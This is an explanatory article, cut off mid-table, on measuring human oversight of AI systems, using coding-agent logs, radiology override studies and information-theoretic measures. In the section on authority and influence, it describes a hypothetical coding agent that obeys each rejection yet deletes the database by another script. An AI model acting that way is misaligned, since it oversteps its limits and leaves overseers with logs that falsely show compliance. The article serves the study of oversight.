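# Measuring who steers an AI system, and detecting when operator control weakens

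## Oversight loops, and what it means to steer one

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when their judgment or a rule calls for it, to make harm rarer or less severe. The person who instructs, approves, corrects or stops the system while it works is its operator, or its reviewer when the task is to judge outputs. The operator and the system form an oversight loop, in which the system proposes or acts, the operator sees some of this and responds, and the response affects what happens next.

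Take a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer has asked it to repair the way an application reads dates. Before each edit or command the agent stops at an approval gate, a point at which it must wait for a person to accept or reject the proposed action. The operator can also interrupt it while it works. Four invented entries from its log might read:

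| Proposal | Response | Response time | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date reader | Accept | 6 s | File changed |
| Run the tests | Accept | 2 s | Tests ran, three failed |
| Clear the test database | Reject, with the note "work on a copy" | 14 s | None |
| Copy the database and test on the copy | Accept | 5 s | Copy made, tests passed |

Real logs come close to this. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, lists what is logged for each tool use: the time spent waiting for a permission decision, the decision (accept or reject), its source and, if the tool ran, whether it succeeded. The source matters because many of these decisions are automatic. If an operator allows file edits for the rest of an interactive session, the log records one human approval and labels every later edit as an automatic acceptance, the same label it gives edits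 allowed by a standing rule. In non-interactive sessions, later matches to a saved rule keep the label of the original human choice, so automatic acceptances look like human ones. Anyone counting acceptances has to separate the human ones from the automatic ones first. The log also omits the text of commands unless someone has turned it on.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the word "loop", pointing out that early diagrams of supervised robots showed a true circuit, in which information flowed from sensors to a person and instructions flowed back to the motors. Most deployed decision systems lack that return path. For example, a clerk who signs off a machine's credit score sends nothing back to the machine. The coding agent does have a return path, since the operator's note in the third row goes back to the agent and leads to the proposal in the fourth.

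### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines being "in" or "on" the loop by a person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they could prevent, change or override it.

An easy test is whether the agent would keep working while the operator slept. It would with a switch, but with a gate it would wait. Scales of automation tend to obscure this difference. On one influential scale, as Baum and Laux note, the computer acts at level 5 only if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, so the change from a gate to a switch looks like just one more step in machine authority.

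The same operator can be both in the loop and on the loop, because the position depends on the decision. The developer is in the loop for every command that waits for their approval, and on the loop for whatever they can only interrupt. Baum and Laux also count writing a rule in advance that forbids deletions (anticipatory) and reading the logs weekly to adjust settings (asynchronous) as work on the loop. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides oversight of agents along broadly similar lines, into post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering.

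Products can move people between these positions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would send each action to an automated check instead of the user. Manual approval returns after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An operator who keeps the new default moves from gate to switch, and sometimes back to gate within hours, so a log that spans the change includes the operator in two different causal roles.

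*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the human as an oracle that a computation consults, and counts a query as real only if the answer can lead to more than one output. Stopping the machine does not count as an output. By that test, a person who can only say yes or no is doing "trivial monitoring", which the paper classes as being on the loop, whereas Baum and Laux class a mandatory sign-off as being in the loop. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Baum and Laux ask whether the output needs the person, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the person can shape it. Rejecting the command to clear the database without comment may save the data, but it does not shape the output. Rejecting it with a note changes what the agent does next, so the query is real over the whole task. Any measurement of the operator's contribution therefore has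 to specify first whether its unit is the single command or the task.

### Authority, influence, control and responsibility

Authority is the recognised right to approve, correct or stop. Influence is how much one party's behaviour changes the other's behaviour or the outcome. An operator can have full authority but no influence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a stop button that does not work. In a subtler case, the operator may reject any command and a coding agent obeys every rejection, but each time the operator refuses to let it clear the database, the agent writes a script that clears it another way. The log would show that the agent complied with every rejection, even though the data had been deleted.

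*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, in which researchers followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of that feedback before it affected students, and used it only once to update the assistant. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the interface was redesigned. Their doubt was reasonable, because for most of the term their feedback did not change the assistant.

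*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A narrower definition is enough for a person supervising one system. Operator control is the ability to notice when the system departs from what is wanted and to change what it does. Either ability can fail alone. The operator with the dead stop button may see the problem coming but be unable to stop the system, and an operator with a working button may miss the problem because they are looking at the wrong screen.

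Control in this sense does not require much action. Suppose an operator watches an agent carry out 200 steps, understands each one, and interrupts once, when the agent is about to overwrite live customer records. The operator controlled all 200 steps despite changing only one, provided they would have caught a fault in any of the others. Baum and Laux make the same point about watchful non-intervention, which changes no output but means that the watcher would have stopped a defective one. A log records only what happened, so it cannot be used to establish whether the operator would have caught those other faults.

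Data from real users are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent left to run also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. Not every interruption is a correction, either. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive.

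Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. Sterz and colleagues require four things of an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive during dull work), and intentions that fit the role. On their account, the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. An organisation therefore cannot make an operator morally responsible just by assigning them the role, though the law may still hold them liable. Gaube and colleagues describe the result of such an assignment as an illusion of control, in which people are held responsible without the agency to prevent harm. An operator whose stop button does not work is in that position. So is one whose approval prompts arrive too fast for anyone to read, but an operator who has time to read the prompts and approves them all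 unread usually is not.

### Two directions of influence

Write P for the agent's proposals and R for the operator's responses. In time order the loop looks like this, with each line running from left to right:

```
agent       P1      P2      P3
              \    /  \    /  \
operator       R1      R2      R3
```

The lines going down are the system's influence on the operator, and the lines going up are the operator's influence on the system. The lines end on different things, so they can all be strong at once. The system can therefore gain influence without the operator losing any.

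Suppose the agent proposes either a small change or a large rewrite, and the operator accepts small changes and rejects rewrites. The agent proposes a rewrite after each acceptance and a small change after each rejection, so the log reads small, accept, large, reject, small, accept, and so on. Each response depends entirely on the proposal before it, and each new proposal depends entirely on the last response. If the operator started accepting everything, every later proposal would be a rewrite. If the agent proposed only small changes, the operator would never reject one.

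An operator has to respond to what the system proposes, so some influence from system to operator is necessary. It becomes a problem when the system also shapes the standard the operator uses to judge those proposals. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and has gradually come to judge which patients are in danger much as the system does. The clinician can still override the system, and the override takes effect, but the judgment behind it comes partly from the system. An agent can also affect which questions reach the operator. On complex tasks in Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of all the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches it had drawn up.

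European law recognises one form of this pull in *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people assigned must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the European Commission include certain uses in employment, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. On Baum and Laux's reading, an approval gate alone would not satisfy the article, because a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement supplies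 no oversight.

### Measuring a link in bits

To put a number on influence one first needs a number for uncertainty. Information theory supplies entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a bet on heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has 0 bits.

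An operator's yes-or-no decision works the same way. Say the agent makes 100 proposals, 50 of them file edits and 50 of them commands. The operator approves 45 of the edits and 5 of the commands. Overall that is 50 approvals in 100, so to someone who cannot see the proposals each decision is a fair coin, with H(R) = 1 bit. Someone who knows the kind of proposal faces a nine-to-one coin in either case. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the kinds of proposal, is the conditional entropy, H(R|P) = 0.47 bits. The difference is the mutual information:

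I(P;R) = H(R) − H(R|P) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

So knowing what the agent proposed removes about half of the uncertainty about what the operator will do.

Mutual information is symmetric, I(P;R) = I(R;P), so it does not show which party influenced the other. Neither may have done so, since a looming deadline might make the agent run more commands and the operator more cautious. Mutual information also does not measure whether the operator's decisions were good. An operator with the opposite habit, who approved 5 of the edits and 45 of the commands, would get the same 0.53 bits. Analysts address direction partly with transfer entropy, which measures how much one party's past improves prediction of the other's next move beyond what the other's own past provides.

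Mutual information with the outcome is an even worse measure of control when control is complete. Suppose the operator redirects the agent every time it is about to touch the live database, and the agent always complies, so the database is untouched in every session. An outcome that never varies has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the operator's responses is also zero. An operator who was absent for a month in which the agent never went near the database would get the same score.

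### Telling bad outputs from good ones

Whether the operator was right is the business of signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and perception. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 outputs of which 20 are bad:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 15 (hits) | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Good outputs | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (correct acceptances) | 80 |

The hit rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of faultiness, that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for good outputs and one for bad, and that the reviewer rejects whatever lies above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves. The response criterion, c,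 is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence of a fault the reviewer requires before rejecting. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.67 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.96

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ (0.67 − 1.28) ≈ 0.30

A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell bad from good at all. A positive c means a leaning towards acceptance.

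Suppose a second reviewer sees the same outputs and rejects 10 of the bad ones and 2 of the good. The hit rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%, so d′ is again 1.96 and c is 0.98. This reviewer detects faults equally well but needs more evidence before acting on them. As a result, five more bad outputs get through and six fewer good ones are rejected. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the faults are, since a deleted record matters more than a misspelt comment. Instructions or incentives may be enough to shift a reviewer's criterion, but a reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information, more time or more training.

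The coding agent's log alone isn't enough to fill in this table. The log records that the operator accepted a command after two seconds, but not whether the command was any good. To find that out, someone has to either judge a sample of the outputs afterwards or plant known errors that the test's designers have blocked from doing harm.

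## Approval rates, overrides and review times, and how they mislead

Organisations that want to know how well their people supervise an AI system usually start by counting operators' decisions, because counting takes little effort, while checking whether the decisions were right takes expert time. Experimenters also measure how far people shift their judgements towards a machine's advice.

| Measure | How to compute it | What people take it to show |
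|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Proposals accepted ÷ proposals a person decided on | Trust or, when very high, inattention |
| Override rate | Outputs the person rejected or contradicted ÷ outputs the person saw | Independent judgement |
| Interruption rate | Stretches of work the person stopped ÷ all stretches of work | Active monitoring |
| Review time | Time from the appearance of an output to the decision | Care |
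| Switch fraction | Initial disagreements in which the person went over to the system's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | The system's pull on a choice |
| Weight of advice | Distance the person moved towards the advice ÷ distance between the first estimate and the advice | The system's pull on a number |

At an approval gate, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate, so the two measure the same thing. Where the system only advises, there is nothing to approve, and an override means that the person disagreed with the system. For example, a radiologist overrides the software by reporting no blood clot on a scan that it flagged.

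### Opposite reviewers with the same approval rate

A coding agent proposes 1,000 actions, and 20 of them are bad. A careful reviewer catches 16 of the bad ones and wrongly rejects about 10 of the 980 good ones, for a total of 26 rejections and an approval rate of 97.4%. Another reviewer, who reads nothing and rejects 2.6% of the proposals at random, has the same approval rate but catches on average only about 0.5 of the 20 bad actions. If the agent improves until only 5 actions in 1,000 are bad, the careful reviewer, with the same skill as before, catches 4 of them and still wrongly rejects about 10 good ones, so the approval rate rises to 98.6%.

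| | Bad actions | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected | Approval rate | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 20 | 16 | 10 | 97.4% | 62% |
| Random reviewer | 20 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 97.4% | 2% |
| Careful reviewer, better agent | 5 | 4 | 10 | 98.6% | 29% |

The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one, and someone watching only that rate might mistake the agent's improvement for a lapse in the reviewer. The last column does distinguish the two reviewers, but it also falls by half when the agent improves, because the careful reviewer makes the same few mistakes on good actions and has fewer bad actions to catch.

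In general, if b is the share of actions that are bad, h the reviewer's hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − bh − (1 − b)f

The log gives the left-hand side of the equation, but all three quantities on the right remain unknown. It does limit how many bad actions the reviewer could have caught. A reviewer who rejected 26 of 1,000 actions caught at most 26 bad ones, so if an audit later finds that 100 were bad, at least 74 got through. A high approval rate is therefore alarming if separate evidence shows that the system often goes wrong, but close to meaningless without such evidence.

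The approval rate also depends on which proposals reach a person. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 actions are routine test runs, the careful reviewer accepts them all, and eventually the reviewer writes a rule to let them through automatically. The reviewer now decides on 300 proposals and still rejects 26, so the approval rate drops from 97.4% to 91.3%, although the same actions go ahead and the same ones are stopped.

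Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Users approve 97% of the prompts they still see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. The rate may have risen because users pay less attention, because the proposals are better, or because of a change in who uses the product and which prompts their rules leave for them to answer.

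These users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times their rejection rate for permission prompts. The difference may not come only from closer reading. A person may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design or have changed their mind about the task, but they have few such reasons to refuse a command that runs the tests. Better evidence for Anthropic's interpretation is that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that experimenters swapped into their permission prompts.

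### Interruptions per turn, per session and per action

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measures full automatic approval per session and interruptions per turn. A session is a whole sitting, and a turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Both rates increase with users' experience, and interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

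Interruptions per turn can therefore rise while interruptions per action fall. For example, a new user who approves each step by hand might interrupt 5 times in 100 turns of four actions each, and also reject 12 proposed actions. An experienced user who lets the agent run might interrupt 9 times in 100 turns of twelve actions each. All of these numbers are invented except the interruption rates per turn.

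| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 400 | 1,200 |
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Interruptions and rejections per 100 actions | 4.25 | 0.75 |

The experienced user steps in almost twice as often per turn as the less experienced user, but less than a fifth as often per action when rejections are counted. Neither figure shows who supervises better, because the experienced user may have stopped every action that needed stopping.

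The last row matters because a change in supervising style changes how the log classifies interventions. If an operator who used to reject bad edits at the approval step now interrupts when they appear on the screen, the rejection rate falls and the interruption rate rises, even though the operator is making the same corrections. Anthropic explains its figures by this kind of shift.

Anthropic gives two other possible explanations for these figures in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The product's default settings at the time also pushed newcomers towards approving each action, so part of the shift may reflect the settings rather than growing trust. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same rise in interruptions that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That reading is also defensible, because although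 the rate nearly doubled, from 5% to 9% of turns, about nine turns in ten still had no interruption.

The experienced users may always have worked differently from other users. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Showing that experience changes how a person supervises would require following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

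More experienced users interrupt more often, but Anthropic's data on its own staff show people stepping in less over time. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest category of task doubled. These findings can both be true because the interruption rate compares levels of experience and is measured per turn, while the staff figures compare months and are measured per session.

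### Rare overrides that were mostly right

Radiology provides the clearest case against treating rare overrides as a sign of rubber-stamping. In a study published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. According to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, the radiologists' reports matched the AI software in 97.8% of cases, which means they overrode it on about one scan in 45.

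Specialist chest radiologists then reviewed every scan on which the original radiologist and the AI had disagreed, and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The original radiologists were right in 85.6% of cases when they dismissed an AI warning, and in 89.8% when they reported a clot that the AI had not flagged. If they had disagreed with the AI on randomly chosen scans, they would have been right on only about one in fifty, which was the AI's error rate on these figures.

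Those few overrides included 15% of the confirmed clots, which radiologists had found and the AI had missed. A reviewer who signed off on every AI result would have raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points, to 100%, and missed about one clot in seven. Clots are uncommon in these scans, so even 15% of them account for few of the decisions.

The study's reported 99.2% sensitivity for radiologists who had seen the AI's result is probably somewhat too high, because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements, which would not include a clot that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked. The share of overrides that were right also changed between versions of the study. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, describes a December 2024 conference presentation of the same scans, in which the radiologists were right in 77% of 708 disagreements.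 Both shares are far above what random disagreement would produce.

A low or falling override rate is ambiguous without a review of the disagreements. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and more than 117,000 scans at another hospital system that had introduced AI for the same diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year, but only 12% by the second. According to the paper, this could be learning, as radiologists found out which flags to believe, or automation bias, as they came to defer to the AI. Later scans do not show which explanation is right, because only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and a real clot on the first scan may have dissolved by the next.

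The same study shows that the most and least engaged radiologists can have the same override rate. The researchers measured engagement by recording how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the AI's alerts in the reading software. Radiologists who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings. Those in between, who did so for 26% of alerts, agreed most often, with 91% of positive findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged group was bypassing the system and the most engaged group was checking it.

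Comparing override rates between systems can be just as misleading. Physicians typically override about half of the rule-based alerts in electronic medical records, such as warnings of drug interactions, according to an estimate in Knowable Magazine. That is over twenty times the Northwell rate. The simpler explanation for the gap is that many of the alerts don't apply to the patient, not that doctors supervise them better.

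### How far advice moves a judgement

People can agree with a system without being influenced by it. The Northwell radiologists saw the AI's result before they reported, so, as Carey notes, the study could not fully measure the AI's effect on their diagnoses. A radiologist who would have found the clot unaided and one who adopted the AI's finding both count as agreeing. To tell them apart, experimenters ask for a judgement before showing the advice and again afterwards.

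*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of decisions in which a person answers first, then sees the system's answer and makes a final choice. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. Suppose two reviewers each decide 100 cases and always keep their answer when the system agrees with it. One initially agrees with the system on 80 cases and switches on 10 of the other 20. The other initially agrees on 50 and switches on 40 of the other 50. Both have an agreement fraction of 90%, but their switch fractions are 50% and 80%.

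*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) already treated switching as the stricter of the two measures. However, the switch fraction can be calculated with different denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes it as a percentage of decisions, without restricting it to initial disagreements. Under that definition, the reviewer who switched on 10 cases scores 10% instead of 50%.

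For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A project manager expects a job to take 100 hours, the AI recommends 140, and the manager settles on 130. The weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted it completely.

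The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had recommended 102 hours and the manager had settled on 106, the weight would be 6/2, or 3. If the AI had recommended exactly 100, the weight would be undefined because the denominator is zero. Researchers exclude cases where the gap is small and cut the ratio off at 0 and 1, but the cut-off hides people who moved away from the advice. A manager who went down to 90 after seeing a recommendation of 140 would have a weight of −0.25, recorded as 0, the same as a manager who never read the recommendation.

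These choices can change the result noticeably. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts and revised them after seeing a recommendation. In a statistical model fitted to all the forecasts that followed advice from a personal AI, that advice had a weight of 0.55. The weight of advice for the same source was 0.41 when computed after dropping gaps below five units and truncating the ratios.

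Neither measure shows whether the change improved the estimate. If the job takes 140 hours, the manager who went from 100 to 130 made a better estimate, but if it takes 100, the same change made it worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore splits initial disagreements by whether the AI was right. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they didn't switch to.

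Merging the two into a single score brings the old problem back. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice, and scored people on how often they either followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. With one overall recommendation, the score was 61.8%. When the researchers added both explanations and separate advice for each type of input, it rose to 66.9%, which looks like better judgement. The parts show otherwise:

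| | Overall advice only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode incorrect advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Combined score | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People had agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The score improved because the AI was right in about three-quarters of the trials, a share calculated from the figures in the table. If the AI had been right in only 40% of trials and people had behaved the same way, the additions would have lowered the score from 53.4% to 52.2%.

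All of these measures need a first judgement, which people seldom make in ordinary work. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that students who use ChatGPT as a primary source of information have no initial decision to switch from. A developer who asks an agent to write a function has none either. Measuring a switch would require the developer to write the function first, which would defeat the purpose of the agent.

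### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

The remaining option is to watch how the person reviews. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who had at least basic skill in Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a silent defect and one had a blatant defect. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Code with a blatant defect failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The experimenters told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality, and showed them after the first round how their solutions had done.

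Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Resolution rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends on which tasks were used. Programming skill was associated with success, but experience with AI agents was not. Beginners resolved 17% of defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

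Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had resolved a defect. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve (79%). In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones. Seeing their first-round results did not noticeably improve how well participants' confidence matched their success.

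People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing ratings between different people was not very informative because some people give high ratings to everything. This is one reason to measure operators against their own norm.

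Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects that they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those that they did not. They spent 62% of that time without typing on the resolved defects, against 43% on the rest. The authors suggest that people were reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during these pauses. These large differences don't establish that slow review catches defects, because part of the extra time may be a result of finding the defect. Someone who finds one then has to get it fixed, which takes time, and waiting for the agent to fix it adds time without typing.

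Sensors added very little. Participants wore a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but none of these reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones, or defective code from correct code. The pulse signal from their smart glasses was too noisy to use. As a group, participants fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect. But the sixteen people with one success and one failure fixed on more points during the success, so a rule based on the pooled data would have got the direction of the difference wrong for them.

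Even the amount of checking was a poor guide. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory check. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, would not necessarily have exposed this. A charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have come to zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

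| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it this way | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes. In five cases they saw output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. Between the rounds, the share of tasks in which participants did some extra evaluation stayed at about 91%, while the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They had chosen better checks and interpreted the results better, perhaps because, as one participant said, the first results suggested there might be a trap.

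Seeing an obvious failure may also have made participants more attentive for a short while. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the paper calls the result suggestive. The study used short exercises with defects the researchers had planted, and no customers depended on the code. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on serious work. The rates may not carry over to real projects, but people there can probably also look busy without testing the right thing.

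### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose watching for patterns in the log instead of single rates. They group these patterns into time-based, override and evidence-seeking signatures, and present them as hints that a reviewer's attention may be failing. Each pattern also has a possible innocent explanation.

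Operator control may be weakening if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or if they don't get longer as the agent's work grows more complex. Both patterns can also have harmless causes. An operator who has seen the same test command two hundred times recognises it in a second, and longer work may come with a better summary or with automatic tests that cover the complicated part. Recorded review times may also include more than the review itself. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the average scan took a steady 3.6 hours from order to diagnosis, which they treat as stable reading time. But that period also includes the wait for the scanner and the queue. If the queue had shortened while the reading lengthened, or the reverse, the total could have stayed at 3.6 hours.

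The warning sign in overrides is that a person disagrees with the agent less over time, or less on more complex work. Mitchell and colleagues say this suggests growing acquiescence "rather than improving agent quality", but improving quality produces the same pattern, as with the better agent in the table of reviewers above. Operators also learn to give clearer instructions, which prevents mistakes they used to reject. On complex work, they may have settled disagreements when reviewing the plan, and so object to fewer individual commands.

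Mitchell and colleagues add a measure of their own, evidence-seeking, which is whether a person asks for more information when the stakes rise. They argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing. But the agent may now show the affected files and a backup plan unprompted, or the reviewer may be opening the files in another window that the log doesn't cover. The measure can also overstate how much review took place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, asking the agent to "check" its work would have counted as evidence-seeking but might not have exposed the defect.

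Evaluators can often directly test innocent explanations for rising approval rates or falling review times. If the agent has improved, independent experts should find fewer bad proposals in a fresh sample than in one from six months ago. If the operator has become quicker through practice, review times should have fallen much more for familiar commands than for unusual ones. An equal fall for both would be harder to attribute to practice.

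Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to target it. For example, an operator who learns that approvals under five seconds count as careless can wait six seconds and then approve without reading.

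## The human share of the outcome

An operator can review every output carefully and still make little difference to the result, because the machine alone would have produced nearly the same one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring that difference as the fraction of the uncertainty about an outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. The paper calls this causal responsibility, and distinguishes it from role responsibility, which is the set of duties an organisation assigns to the operator. This section uses the plainer term "human share of the outcome" because the measure does not determine who should be held accountable for the result.

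### From four stages to one ratio

The model divides the joint work of a person and a machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The person, the machine or both can do each stage. In a bank's fraud check, for example, the software might read the transactions and estimate the chance of fraud. A clerk might then add what they know about the customer and decide whether to block the payment, and the software would carry out that decision.

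Write Y₁ to Yₘ for the information the machine acquires, Yₐ for its analysis, Yₛ for the action it selects, and Z for the action that finally takes place. With H for entropy, the general measure is

human share = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen everything the machine acquired, concluded and selected. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises inside the joint system, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. The share is 0 if the machine's variables fully determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

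Many machines only sort cases into two classes and leave the choice to a person. If Y is the machine's classification and X is the human's choice, the measure reduces to

human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Suppose the machine answers yes and no equally often, and the operator follows it 90% of the time in either case. The operator then also answers yes half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the machine's answer can predict the operator's choice 90% of the time, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits and the human share is 0.47. If the operator follows the machine 99% of the time, the human share is 0.08.

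| Machine's answers the operator follows | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

This operator's share was 0.47, although the operator contradicted the machine in only one case in ten. Nobody could predict which cases those would be, so almost half the uncertainty about the outcome remained. The share is therefore not the percentage of cases the operator decided.

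### An ideal operator beside a weapon system

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or a look-alike. In their main example, one object in five is a target. The machine and the operator observe different properties of the object, such as its electromagnetic signature and its appearance, and each has its own sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from look-alikes.

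They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is, values the outcomes as its designers do, and makes the best use of both sources. Such an operator needs less evidence to fire when the machine reports a target, and more when it does not. Douer and Meyer then varied both sensitivities from 0.6, which is weak, to 3, which is strong:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human share |
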